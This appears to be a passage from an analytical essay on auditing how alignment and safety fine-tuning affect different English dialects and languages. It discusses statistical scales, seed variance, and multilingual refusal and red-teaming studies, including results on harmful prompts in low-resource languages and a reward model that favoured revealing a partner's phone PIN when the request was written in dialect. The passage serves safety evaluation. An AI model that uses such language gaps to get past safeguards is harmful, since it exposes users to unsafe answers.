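These invented scores are close to Mistral's after fine-tuning, which were about 37% and 23%. The 1-point gap that Ryan and colleagues report before training is also compatible with a true gap of 3 points. The choice of scale matters here too. In log-odds, which are log(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, the difference between the American and Indian gains is only about 1.9 standard errors, mostly because the low starting rates are uncertain.

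Their additional tests show how much answer format can matter. Qwen1.5-7B appeared to get worse at the game after alignment because it had begun to explain its guesses, and the explanations ran past the limit of 10 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the researchers raised the limit to 100 and used the model's own chat format, the aligned version did better than the base version, and best in American English. A second Chinese model, Yi-6B, gained 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian. Chance could easily explain this different order, but the result is still a reason not to assume that fine-tuning always favors American English.

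Whatever its cause, the larger gap means that Indian users of the fine-tuned model get fewer correct answers than American users. But a developer who believes that fine-tuning damaged the model's grasp of Indian English will look for the problem in the fine-tuning data, when it may date from the original training. To check whether the problem predates fine-tuning, an auditor could include a few worked examples in the prompt to show the base model the required form of answer. The auditor could also measure the probability that the model assigns to the secret word, which can differ between dialects even when the model never produces the word.

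### Dialect or difficulty

The games also differ between countries. Eisenstein and colleagues drew the secret words from one pool and tried to remove those that were unfamiliar in some countries, but they think the pool still favors Western people and things. Nigerian players skipped 24% of the words, while American players skipped 12%.

Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi (2024), in *Evaluating Dialect Robustness of Language Models via Conversation Understanding*, found that word-guessing games took 6.8 turns on average in Indian English and 4.1 in American English. The gap remained when they tested larger models. GPT-4 named the word in 67.8% of the American games and 45.6% of the Indian ones.

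They then tried to separate the effect of dialect from that of content. They had GPT-4 rewrite the Indian transcripts without dialect features, which should have closed the gap if those features caused it. GPT-4's accuracy on the rewritten transcripts was 45.8%, almost the same as before. Llama 3 70B improved by 2 points and GPT-3.5 by about 5, but both stayed far below their scores on the American transcripts. When they instead used a program to insert Indian features into the American transcripts, accuracy fell by 6 to 13 points. Both methods had flaws. GPT-4 sometimes summarized a conversation instead of rewriting it, and the program may have produced English that nobody speaks. Still, dialect features probably account for only part of the gap, and much of the rest may come from how the players described the words.

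Comparing scores before and after alignment doesn't remove this problem. If the Indian games are harder for reasons unrelated to dialect, a model that starts near zero will gain less on them. The difficulty of the games may therefore explain an apparent uneven effect on speakers of Indian English.

### Significant in one group, not significant in another

Preference training changed the scores much less than supervised fine-tuning did. Between Mistral SFT and Zephyr, accuracy rose significantly in American English but not in Indian or Nigerian English. Between OpenChat and Starling, no change was significant, but accuracy fell most in Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues suggest from these results that preference training also widens the gap between American English and other dialects.

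Comparing the p-values in the hormone-therapy trials would be the same mistake. Gelman and Stern (2006), in *The Difference Between "Significant" and "Not Significant" Is Not Itself Statistically Significant*, give an example in which one study estimates an effect of 25 and another estimates 10, each with a standard error of 10. The first result is highly significant and the second is far from significant, but the difference between them is 15 with a standard error of 14, so the two studies are compatible. Comparing p-values can also hide a difference. A third, much larger study estimates an effect of 2.5 with a standard error of 1. It has the same p-value as the first study, but its estimate is a tenth of the size, and the difference between those two estimates is significant.

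Unequal group sizes make the mistake more likely in the dialect study. Suppose that preference training raised accuracy by exactly 5 points in every dialect, and that the standard error for American English was 2.2. With the numbers of games given above, the standard errors for the smaller groups would be larger, and a researcher who measured exactly 5 points in each would get these results:

| Dialect | Games | Change (points) | Standard error | p-value |
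|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 414 | +5 | 2.2 | 0.02 |
| Nigerian | 257 | +5 | 2.8 | 0.07 |
| Indian | 212 | +5 | 3.1 | 0.10 |

Only the American change is significant, although every interaction is zero, meaning that alignment has the same effect on all three dialects. In real samples, the measured changes would vary by chance, and American English alone would show a significant rise about 22% of the time. So the pattern Ryan and colleagues found is weak evidence of a growing gap. They would need an interaction test to support their claim.

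The large fall for Nigerian English in Starling is even weaker evidence. If the three results differed only by chance, the lowest would be Indian or Nigerian English about two times in three. The probability is slightly higher than that because these groups are smaller and their results vary more.

### Nine languages

Ryan and colleagues also tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu. The models had to answer questions about a passage, by extracting the answer from the passage in one test and by choosing among four answers in the other.

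Zephyr did significantly worse than its base model in six of the nine languages on the extraction test. On the multiple-choice test, no model got significantly worse in any language, and scores improved in most languages. An auditor who ran only one test would have reached a very different conclusion depending on which one they chose. Scoring may partly explain the difference. The researchers scored the multiple-choice test from the probabilities that a model assigned to the letters A to D, so a change in how the model words its answers could lower its score only on the extraction test.

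Comparing four chat models with their base models in nine languages on two tests takes 72 comparisons, or 126 with the intermediate versions. Ryan and colleagues used a significance threshold of 0.05 for each and reported no correction for multiple comparisons. If training had changed nothing, 72 comparisons would produce about 3.6 significant results by chance, half of them losses. Chance can't explain one model's six losses in nine languages, since it would produce about 0.2 losses on average. But before naming any one of the six languages as harmed, an auditor should check its p-value against a stricter threshold.

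Bengali stands out because all four chat models did worse on the extraction test in that language, by between 0.8% for Starling and 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat. Ryan and colleagues attribute this to the fine-tuning data. They found only 71 Bengali examples among the roughly 1.3 million in Tülu's, and none in Zephyr's.

More generally, they argue that the amount of non-English data explains which models improved. About 13% of Tülu's fine-tuning data was in other languages, even though its developers wanted an English assistant, and Starling's data came partly from the same sources. Zephyr's data was 99.9% English. Tülu and Starling improved in most languages on the extraction test, while Zephyr got worse in most. Base models can't fully explain this difference, because Starling and Zephyr both come from Mistral.

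The explanation is less convincing for Bengali itself. After training on the same 71 examples, Tülu improved on the multiple-choice test in all nine languages, including Bengali. A shortage of Bengali data might damage one skill and not another, but the researchers looked for the shortage only after seeing the loss. They also used models that other people had trained, so they could not test whether adding Bengali data would remove the loss.

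### Reward models and African American English

Later studies have looked more closely at how preference training handles dialect. Many developers train a language model to produce answers that get high scores from a reward model, which stands in for human raters. If the reward model scores text in a dialect inaccurately, the language model might learn the same error.

*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. The researchers converted these texts into African American English, which they call African American Language, using rules that linguists and speakers had checked. The content stayed the same in both versions, unlike in the guessing games.

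All 17 reward models picked the better answer less often in the converted texts, by 4 points on average. The drop was significant for 12 of them after a Holm correction, which limits the chance of even one false positive among the 17 tests to 5%. The other five had drops of 1 or 2 points, which were not significant, but this doesn't show that they treat the dialects equally. Some errors concerned safety. One reward model preferred a refusal when the user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in mainstream English, but preferred an answer that gave a number when the question was "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

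The researchers also checked whether reward models give lower scores to African American English. On the converted texts, all 17 did. But on 2,365 pairs of texts that people had written, mostly tweets, six models gave significantly higher scores to mainstream English and nine to African American English. The models may have scored the converted texts lower because the conversion rules produced unnatural text. But the tweets had no prompts and don't much resemble the answers that reward models normally score. The size of the bias, and for many of the models its direction, will remain uncertain until someone collects natural prompts and answers in both dialects.

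A biased reward model also doesn't necessarily produce a biased language model. Ryan and colleagues used Starling's reward model to rank countries by scoring answers to 554 questions, such as which country has the best flag. The ranking closely matched American opinion in a 2017 poll, with a correlation of 0.93. But the ranking from Starling itself resembled those of other Mistral-based models and had little in common with the reward model's ranking. They suggest that preference training doesn't change a model's answers on subjects that the training prompts don't cover. If few of those prompts are in African American English, preference training may also leave the model's treatment of that dialect unchanged.

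### Before-and-after studies since 2024

Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning to What?*, measured the effect of preference training on dialect bias directly. They trained Llama 3 8B with three methods, using a standard set of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. Before and after, they showed the model tweets in African American English and versions with the same meaning in standard English, and measured how likely it was to describe the writer with each of a list of traits. The score for a trait t is

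score(t) = average of log [P(t | African American English tweet) / P(t | standard English version)].

A positive score means the model associates the trait more with African American English. Before training, the model associated both very unfavorable and very favorable traits with African American English, and neutral traits with standard English. None of the three methods changed this pattern much. The researchers judged this mainly by comparing fitted curves, so they could have missed a modest change. They also trained only a small set of added parameters. Meta's own Llama 3 Instruct, which had much more training, associated most traits with standard English.

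Training aimed at dialect bias can reduce it, but the result depends on the test. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) trained models to give the same trait ratings to both dialect versions of a tweet. This reduced the rating gap for some traits when the models saw one tweet at a time, but not consistently when they saw both versions together.

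In two other studies, training narrowed a gap between dialects. Srirag, Sahoo and Joshi fine-tuned Llama 3 70B separately on American and Indian rounds of the guessing game, and accuracy rose by 4.8 points in American English and 10.6 in Indian English. The difference between those gains is less than one standard error, since there were only 160 Indian test games. For GPT-3.5, the gains were about equal. *DialectLLM* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on nine dialects raised its accuracy at identifying Nigerian English from 27.3% to 55.3%, and at identifying American English from 62.5% to 76.6%. But the American samples were letters and the Nigerian ones were conversations, and a model that recognizes a dialect may still serve its speakers poorly.

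*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested six larger models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, and found that all of them preferred a standard English continuation even when the preceding text was in African American English. All six had already been instruction-trained, so the result doesn't show whether that training caused, strengthened or weakened the preference. Running the same test on the base versions, where developers have released them, would help answer that.

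## Twelve European languages: a controlled test of English-only safety training

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, trained the same two models on safety data in different sets of languages, then compared how often each version gave unsafe answers in 12 European languages. Ryan and colleagues couldn't vary the training data in this way because other people had trained the models they studied.

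### The experiment

The researchers started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.1 70B, with about 8 and 70 billion parameters, whose refusals other developers had removed. They restored the refusals with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of preference training that needs no reward model. DPO uses pairs of answers to the same prompt, one preferred and one rejected, and increases this margin:

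margin = log [P_new(preferred) / P_start(preferred)] − log [P_new(rejected) / P_start(rejected)],

where P_start is the probability that the starting model gives to an answer and P_new is the probability after training. The larger the margin already is for a pair, the less that pair changes the model.

Their dataset, RefusEU, pairs each harmful question with a refusal (preferred) and a harmful answer (rejected). It has 2,889 training pairs in each language, which they combined into four training sets:

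- balanced: all 12 languages (34,668 pairs)
- high-resource only: English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese (17,334 pairs)
- English only (2,889 pairs)
- no English: the other 11 languages (31,779 pairs)

They class the remaining six languages, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian, as low-resource.

The test has 1,400 harmful prompts in each language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Two classifiers judged the answers, and GPT-4o-mini settled their disagreements. Automated judges like these can be less accurate in some languages than in others. A language model wrote the prompts separately in each language, so the Slovenian test may be harder or easier than the Lithuanian one. Such differences in difficulty matter less when we compare two versions of a model in the same language.

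### Opposite results from two models

The tables give the unsafe-answer rate, in percent, before training and after each kind of training.

| Llama 3.1 70B | Before | Balanced | High-resource only | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.14 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.05 | 2.36 |
| Polish | 88.93 | 0.55 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 8.25 |
| Slovak | 72.14 | 0.71 | 5.76 | 13.54 | 0.42 |
| Slovenian | 73.29 | 1.47 | 11.14 | 19.80 | 4.17 |
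| Lithuanian | 50.43 | 0.29 | 5.91 | 8.21 | 1.94 |
| Latvian | 57.29 | 1.13 | 6.71 | 7.50 | 1.79 |
| Average, 6 high-resource | 67.17 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 1.17 | 1.17 |
| Average, 6 low-resource | 68.69 | 0.77 | 5.18 | 9.06 | 2.86 |
| Average, all 12 | 67.93 | 0.47 | 2.89 | 5.12 | 2.01 |

| Llama 3.1 8B | Before | Balanced | High-resource only | English only | No English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 74.71 | 1.21 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 2.50 |
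| Polish | 78.96 | 5.80 | 1.80 | 2.04 | 2.02 |
| Slovak | 62.14 | 9.23 | 5.00 | 3.63 | 3.61 |
| Slovenian | 58.21 | 1.82 | 3.07 | 2.09 | 1.09 |
| Lithuanian | 41.93 | 6.94 | 5.67 | 3.41 | 3.63 |
| Latvian | 53.89 | 8.89 | 5.40 | 6.16 | 5.34 |
| Average, 6 high-resource | 59.77 | 1.06 | 2.56 | 1.76 | 1.36 |
| Average, 6 low-resource | 58.99 | 5.98 | 3.85 | 3.29 | 2.89 |
| Average, all 12 | 59.38 | 3.52 | 3.20 | 2.52 | 2.13 |

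For the 70B model, English-only training almost eliminated unsafe answers in English but left rates of 19.8% in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Balanced training reduced these to 1.5% and 0.7%. A developer who tested only in English would have seen no reason to prefer the balanced data.

For the 8B model, balanced training had the worst average of the four. In Slovak, the unsafe-answer rate was 9.2% after balanced training and 3.6% after English-only training. The Slovak gap is about 14 standard errors in favor of balanced training for the 70B model and about 6 in favor of English-only training for the 8B model, so the choice of prompts can't explain the reversal.

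The paper's text doesn't match these figures. Krasnodębska and colleagues write that balanced training gave the lowest unsafe-answer rates for both models. The copy on Kusa's website has the same table and sentence, and NASK, the Polish research institute where two of the researchers work, repeats the claim on the project's page. In the abstract in the conference proceedings, Krasnodębska and colleagues claim only that multilingual training can improve safety, which the results for both models support.

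The table is more likely to be right than the sentence. On RTP-LX, a separate test of toxic output, balanced training was again the worst of the four for the 8B model (2.23%) and English-only training the best (0.99%), and the paper's text matches these numbers. But the table may also contain errors. It lists an unsafe-answer rate of 2.25% in Polish for the original 8B model, with its refusals intact, while another table in the same paper lists 13.21%. It also lists a rate of 0.05% in English for the 70B model. Out of 1,400 answers, that would be less than one unsafe answer, so some figures must come from a different number of answers.

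### Refusals in the wrong language

The 8B model had low rates after English-only training, but it also answered less often in the language of the prompt. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that it answered 73.8% of Slovak prompts in Slovak and 82.1% of Czech prompts in Czech before this training, but only 23.4% and 40.8% afterwards. A refusal in English counts as safe, but it is of little use to someone who reads only Slovak. Balanced training caused similar drift in other languages, and the share of French prompts answered in French fell from 97.9% to 22.3%. The 70B model nearly always answered in the language of the prompt.

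Each version also completed 50 harmless tasks per language, such as rephrasing a sentence, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5 for correctness. In the six low-resource languages, the 8B model averaged 2.05 before training, 1.71 after balanced training and 1.14, close to the minimum, after English-only training. Some identical entries in the fluency and correctness tables look like copying errors, so these scores are only a rough guide. But they suggest that English-only training was not the better choice overall for this model, even though it produced fewer unsafe answers.

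False refusals might be part of the reason. In RefusEU the preferred answer is always a refusal, so a model could reduce its loss by refusing everything. The researchers didn't measure false refusals, which an auditor would need to do before recommending any of the four training sets.

### Does safety training in English transfer?

English-only training transferred to some extent, since it reduced unsafe answers in all 12 languages for both models. It is harder to tell how far it falls short of balanced training, because the balanced set has twelve times as many pairs as the English-only set. The 70B model might have done better in Slovenian with the balanced set because it was trained on Slovenian refusals or because it was trained on more refusals overall. But the high-resource set has six times as many pairs as the English-only set and still left an unsafe-answer rate of 11.1% in Slovenian,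 so the amount of data is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each of the other 11 languages separately, using the same number of pairs each time. In 7 of the 11 languages, the model gave fewer unsafe answers after training on English than after training on the language itself. In Latvian, for example, the unsafe answer rate was 6.2% after English training and 8.1% after Latvian training. Transfer in the other direction was much weaker. After Latvian training, the rate in English was 35.0%.

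Safety training in English transferred better to Czech, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish than training in a related language did. In Czech, for example, the unsafe-answer rate was 2.4% after training on English and 5.6% after training on Polish. These figures don't support the researchers' other conclusion, that safety transfers best between related languages such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish.

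Miao, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Bridges Safety?*, offer a possible explanation for why training in English works so well. They looked for the internal units that contribute most to refusals in English and nine other languages, and for the connections between those units. When they replaced the activity in connections shared by English and another language with its average on harmless prompts, Llama 3.1 8B's average unsafe-answer rate outside English rose from 31.4% to 52.7%. Doing the same to an equal number of random connections had almost no effect. Before this change, the model was also safer in languages that shared more connections with English. If English training strengthens the shared connections, it should help most in languages that have many of them, though Miao and colleagues did not test Slovenian or Slovak.

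Safety training can also make a model less safe in some languages. On one test in the same study, ordinary DPO reduced unsafe answers from Llama 3.1 8B in all five languages that Miao and colleagues report separately. A variant called rDPO reduced them in Chinese (from 12.5% to 5.8%) and Korean (19.2% to 11.5%) but increased them in English (1.5% to 6.4%), Bengali (40.1% to 60.7%) and Swahili (48.6% to 56.6%). The percentages are consistent with about 520 prompts per language. Assuming that number, the Gail-Simon statistic is about 26 and the p-value is far below 0.001, which is strong evidence that rDPO made this model safer in some languages and less safe in others, at least on prompts like these.

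*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (2026) reports a similar but much weaker result, in which a multilingual training method reduced unsafe answers from Llama 3.2 1B in seven languages but increased them in Hebrew, from 109 to 135 out of 313. The increase is 2.1 standard errors, which gives a Gail-Simon statistic of 4.6, below the threshold of 9.3 for eight languages.

### Three scales, three conclusions

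An auditor might ask whether English-only training helped Slovenian users more than Lithuanian users. In the 70B model, the unsafe-answer rate fell from 73.29% to 19.80% in Slovenian and from 50.43% to 8.21% in Lithuanian.

The rates fall by 53.5 and 42.2 percentage points, a difference of 11.3 points. The four rates have standard errors of 1.18, 1.07, 1.34 and 0.73 points, so the difference has a standard error of 2.20 points and z is about 5. The auditor concludes that the training helped Slovenian users more.

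In log-odds, or log(r/(1 − r)) for a rate r, the changes are

Slovenian: log(0.1980/0.8020) − log(0.7329/0.2671) = −1.40 − 1.01 = −2.41,

Lithuanian: log(0.0821/0.9179) − log(0.5043/0.4957) = −2.41 − 0.02 = −2.43.

The standard error of each log-odds is 1/√(n × r(1 − r)). The difference between the two changes is only 0.02, with a standard error of 0.14, so z is about 0.2. The auditor now finds no evidence of an uneven effect.

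A third scale, the share of unsafe answers that the training eliminated, reverses the first conclusion. This share was 73% in Slovenian and 84% in Lithuanian, and the difference is also highly significant.

| Scale | Slovenian | Lithuanian | z for the difference | Who benefited more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | −53.5 | −42.2 | 5.1 | Slovenian users |
| Share of unsafe answers eliminated | 73% | 84% | 4.7 | Lithuanian users |
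| Log-odds | −2.41 | −2.43 | 0.2 | No clear difference |

All three calculations are correct. They disagree because the two languages started from different rates. When two groups start at different rates and both change, equal changes on one scale are nearly always unequal on another. The auditor therefore needs to specify the scale when asking whether an interaction exists.

### Which scale to use

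Percentage points measure the practical effect of the training. If people send the model 10,000 harmful requests in each language, the training prevents about 5,350 unsafe answers in Slovenian and 4,220 in Lithuanian. Someone deciding whether the model is fit for Slovenian users should also look at the rate after training, when one harmful request in five still gets an unsafe answer.

Log-odds are more useful for comparing how strongly the training acted in the two languages. A change of −2.4 in log-odds lowers a rate of 50% to about 8% and a rate of 5% to about 0.5%. The second drop is much smaller in percentage points because the rate started lower. On the log-odds scale, English training seems to have carried over to Slovenian and Lithuanian about equally well. But the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.26 to +0.30, so the effect on the odds could still differ by up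 to about a third.

Log-odds have two weaknesses here. First, the change in the log-odds of the overall unsafe rate depends on how varied the prompts are. Suppose a model answers half the prompts unsafely 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and training reduces the log-odds for every prompt by 2.2. The overall rate falls from 50% to about 26%, a change of only −1.1 in log-odds. A language with more varied prompts would therefore seem to benefit less. Second, the log-odds are minus infinity when the unsafe rate is zero, as it was for the 70B model in English, Spanish and Portuguese after balanced training. A common fix is to add half an answer to each count, but then a single unsafe answer in 1,400 changes the log-odds by 1.1, while the rate changes by only 0.07 percentage points.

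Some conclusions don't depend on the scale. English-only training helped English users of the 70B model more than Slovenian users in percentage points (81 against 53), in the share of unsafe answers eliminated (over 99.9% against 73%) and in log-odds (−9.1 against −2.4). The direction of a change within one group is also the same on every scale, because log-odds rise whenever the rate rises. So an update that truly helps one group and harms another does so on every scale, though the p-value may vary a little.

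To compare the sizes of effects, the auditor has to choose a scale before seeing the results, ideally in a preregistration. Otherwise the Slovenian and Lithuanian figures could be used to support any of three conclusions. Percentage points are the better main measure for most audits because they show the change in how often users get unsafe answers. An auditor studying how safety training transfers might reasonably choose log-odds instead.

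### One training run per condition

The standard errors so far allow for the choice of prompts but not for chance in the training itself. Training involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, and a number called the random seed determines them. Two runs with identical data and different seeds produce different models. Krasnodębska and colleagues report one run for each training set and model, so the gap they measured between two training sets is

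measured gap = effect of the data + (run A's deviation − run B's deviation) + chance variation from prompts.

Adding prompts shrinks only the last term. Similarly, if doctors gave a drug to one patient and a placebo to another, then measured each patient's blood pressure 1,400 times, they would know both blood pressures precisely but still not know whether the drug works.

For the 8B model, the average unsafe-answer rate was 1.0 points higher after balanced training than after English-only training. The standard error from sampling prompts is about 0.2 points, so the gap is highly significant by the usual test. But the gap would mean little if two runs on the same data often differed by a point.

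One result for the 70B model suggests that training runs vary. The model gave unsafe answers to 8.25% of Polish prompts after training without English, which included 2,889 Polish pairs, but to 0.10% after high-resource training, which included no Polish. Training on Polish refusals seems unlikely to make a model less safe in Polish, so an unlucky run or an error in the table are both plausible explanations.

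Other studies have measured this variation directly. The closest match is *Safety for Whom?* (2026), which covers safety training of a similarly sized model, Qwen3-8B. It compares two seeds for each of three training recipes at up to 12 checkpoints. The largest difference between seeds was 2.3 points in the unsafe-answer rate and 8.0 points in false refusals on XSTest. An auditor would therefore need more runs to detect an uneven effect on false refusals than on unsafe answers.

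Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, trained 150 models of 1 billion parameters each, using 25 sets of pretraining data, three pretraining runs per set, and two safety-training seeds per run. Estimating the average rate for a set of pretraining data from a single model gave a standard error of 3.44 points. Using three separately pretrained models reduced this to 1.99. When the researchers compared two sets using one model from each, they got the order wrong 23.4% of the time.

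Most of that error came from pretraining, which doesn't vary between the RefusEU conditions because they share a starting model. The pretraining run accounted for 32% of the variance between models, and the seed of the later training for 19%. If we split the variance behind the 3.44 points in the same proportion, the later seed alone contributes a standard deviation of about 2.1 points. However, the judge model in this study labeled about 53% of the answers as non-refusals, and an audit of its labels put the true share nearer 28%. Either rate can vary more than the rates of 1% to 10% in RefusEU.

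The variation can be larger. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned models on ordinary instructions with five seeds each. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model complied with 73% or 82% of harmful requests depending on the seed, although some of that gap came from randomness in the answers. Larger models vary too. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), which measured accuracy rather than safety, describes three runs of the same Greek fine-tuning on a 35-billion-parameter model. Accuracy was 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%, and the standard deviation of 4.4 points was larger than the effect of any data change the researchers tried.

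There is also some reason to expect less variation in RefusEU. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) compares three seeds on three models and finds that DPO generally made the results less sensitive to the seed.

### How many runs

Suppose results from the same training data vary between runs with a standard deviation of s, and the data has a true effect of D. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, an auditor needs about 16 × (s/D)² runs for each training set. The numbers in the table are slightly higher because the auditor also has to estimate s from the same runs.

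| True effect of the data (points) | Runs needed if s = 1 point | If s = 2 points | If s = 4 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 64 | 253 |
| 2 | 6 | 17 | 64 |
| 4 | 3 | 6 | 17 |
| 8 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| 16 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

For the 70B model, the gap between English-only and balanced training in Slovenian is 18.3 points, large enough that two or three runs of each would probably confirm it. The true gap may be somewhat smaller, since Slovenian is the worst of 12 languages. Confirming the 1-point difference in the 8B model's averages could take anywhere from 17 to 64 runs of each kind, so we can't yet tell which training set is safer for that model.

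Three runs per training set would be a sensible minimum, because they give a rough estimate of s. This is practical for small models. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* used three seeds for every combination of model and language, and covered 357 models.

An auditor comparing two languages should calculate the gap between them in each run and use the standard deviation of those gaps as s. If an unlucky seed raises the rate of unsafe answers equally in Slovenian and Lithuanian, the gap stays the same, so the auditor needs fewer runs. If the seed affects only one language, as may have happened with Polish, the gap could vary more than either language's rate does. The seed studies described here measured overall rates, so an auditor will have to estimate s for a language gap from repeated runs.

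## Yoruba, Pidgin and other African languages: separating safety from comprehension and judging errors

Repeating a training run shows how much a gap between languages varies by chance, but it doesn't reveal errors that every run shares. Two such errors are common outside English. A model can look safe because it didn't understand a harmful request and gave a useless answer, and the judge model that labels answers as safe or unsafe can make more mistakes in one language than in another. Either error can make the effects of safety fine-tuning look uneven when they aren't, or hide a real difference.

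### Gaps between languages since 2023

In 2023, researchers reported that harmful prompts succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time in low-resource languages, which have little text available for training models, and less than 15% of the time in high-resource ones. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) includes this result in a review of 50 studies and concludes that a safety gap persists. Another review, *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), lists biased evaluation as a challenge in this research.

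Results for newer models are more mixed. *LinguaSafe* (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models in 12 languages and found that English was the safest language for only four of them. On its vulnerability score, where lower is safer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 14.0 in English, 5.9 in Thai and 28.3 in Hungarian.

Government AI safety institutes have also jointly tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 in ten languages, with people checking the answers (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*). Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, but every language came within about 10% to 15% of the English result. On privacy, English did worse than the best other language, by about 8 points for one model and 14 for the other. A later exercise tested agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. English was only marginally safer overall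 and was less safe in some cases, according to *International joint testing exercise*, a summary by the British government's AI Security Institute.

In the broadest recent comparison, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek models in ten languages. Of the 61 combinations of model and sampling settings, 22 were least safe in English. Grok models gave unsafe answers to 22.0% of harmful prompts in English and 12.3% in Bengali, while GPT models often did worst in Swahili or Javanese. Sixteen of the 22 combinations are Grok models, and many are the same model with different settings, so they are not 22 independent results.

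Gaps between languages persisted in models released in 2025, but most were much smaller than GPT-4's, and English was sometimes the less safe language. These tests don't include the strongest models of late 2026, and Swahili is the only African language that any of the tests covers.

### The Yoruba and Pidgin study

Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, tested six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Yoruba has about 42 million speakers in Nigeria, Benin and Togo. Nigerian Pidgin is a creole that shares much of its vocabulary with English.

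The researchers assembled 400 harmful English prompts, 100 each on hate and abuse, harmful instructions, political manipulation, and cultural stereotypes. They adapted 172 from existing tests and wrote the other 228 about Nigerian situations, such as false election claims on WhatsApp. A native speaker translated the prompts into Pidgin, and a Yoruba linguist corrected a machine translation into Yoruba.

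Two native speakers of each language then scored answers for harmfulness, helpfulness and comprehension, and a third person settled disagreements. The results come from 2,160 answers, about 120 for each model in each language. Agreement between the scorers, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.64 to 1.00. Kappa is 0 when two people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

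| Model | Unsafe answers: English | Yoruba | Pidgin | Prompts understood: English | Yoruba | Pidgin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 18% | 41% | 23% | 50% | 72% | 55% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 13% | 6% | 12% | 98% | 92% | 98% |
| Aya 101 | 60% | 25% | 48% | 68% | 28% | 52% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16% | 31% | 31% | 74% | 31% | 68% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34% | 11% | 46% | 82% | 8% | 50% |
| Qwen3 32B | 13% | 1% | 28% | 99% | 8% | 87% |

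GPT-4o mini's unsafe-answer rate was 23 percentage points higher in Yoruba than in English. The standard error is about 6 points, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, even though the study made 12 comparisons with English. The model refused 47% of the English prompts but only 1% of the Yoruba ones. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed almost no gap between Pidgin and English and was, if anything, slightly safer in Yoruba than in English.

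Aya 101, a model trained on 101 languages including Yoruba, looked 35 points safer in Yoruba than in English. But it refused none of the Yoruba prompts and understood only 28% of them. Some of its answers were stock phrases unrelated to the request.

Pidgin may be riskier than Yoruba for models like Qwen3 32B, which understood too little Yoruba to do much harm. The model understood most Pidgin prompts. Compared with English, it refused slightly fewer of them and gave unsafe answers about twice as often.

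Anyanwu and colleagues tested each model once, so their results show gaps between languages but not the effect of any update. Still, an auditor comparing two versions of a model will run into the same problem with comprehension.

### When better comprehension looks like worse safety

If a model can give a harmful answer only to a prompt it understands, then

unsafe-answer rate = share of prompts understood × share of understood prompts that get an unsafe answer.

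For Aya 101, the second share is 60/68 (88%) in English and 25/28 (89%) in Yoruba. The apparent gain in safety disappears, but the Yoruba figure comes from only about 34 answers, so the true difference could be more than 10 points either way.

This calculation doesn't work for every model in the study. Llama 3.1 8B gave harmful answers to 11% of the Yoruba prompts but understood only 8%, so the scorers must have counted as harmful some answers that showed no understanding. The model sometimes repeated a prompt word for word, and a repeated insult might count as harmful.

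GPT-4o mini's comprehension scores are also odd, since it surely understands English better than Yoruba. Its English comprehension score (50%) and refusal rate (47%) add up to nearly 100%, so the scorers probably counted its refusals as failures to understand. They can't have done the same for Gemini, which refused 69% of the English prompts and scored 98% for comprehension. GPT-4o mini was more often unsafe in Yoruba than in English however its refusals are counted. Among prompts scored as understood, it answered 57% unsafely in Yoruba and 36% in English. If we count every refusal as understood, the figures are 56% and 19%.

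Now suppose a developer updates a model like Aya. The update halts about half of the unsafe answers to prompts the model understands, and also teaches it much more Yoruba:

| | Prompts understood | Unsafe answers among these | Unsafe-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, before | 68% | 88% | 60% |
| English, after | 68% | 50% | 34% |
| Yoruba, before | 28% | 89% | 25% |
| Yoruba, after | 80% | 50% | 40% |

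The update improved the model's refusals about equally in English and Yoruba, but the unsafe-answer rate fell by 26 points in English and rose by 15 in Yoruba. An auditor who looked only at these rates would wrongly conclude that the update had made refusals worse in Yoruba.

People who ask for harmful help in Yoruba now get it more often, and the developer should not dismiss this rise as an artifact. But going back to the old version would protect people only by making the model useless to Yoruba speakers again. The developer needs to strengthen refusals in Yoruba to match the model's new ability in the language.

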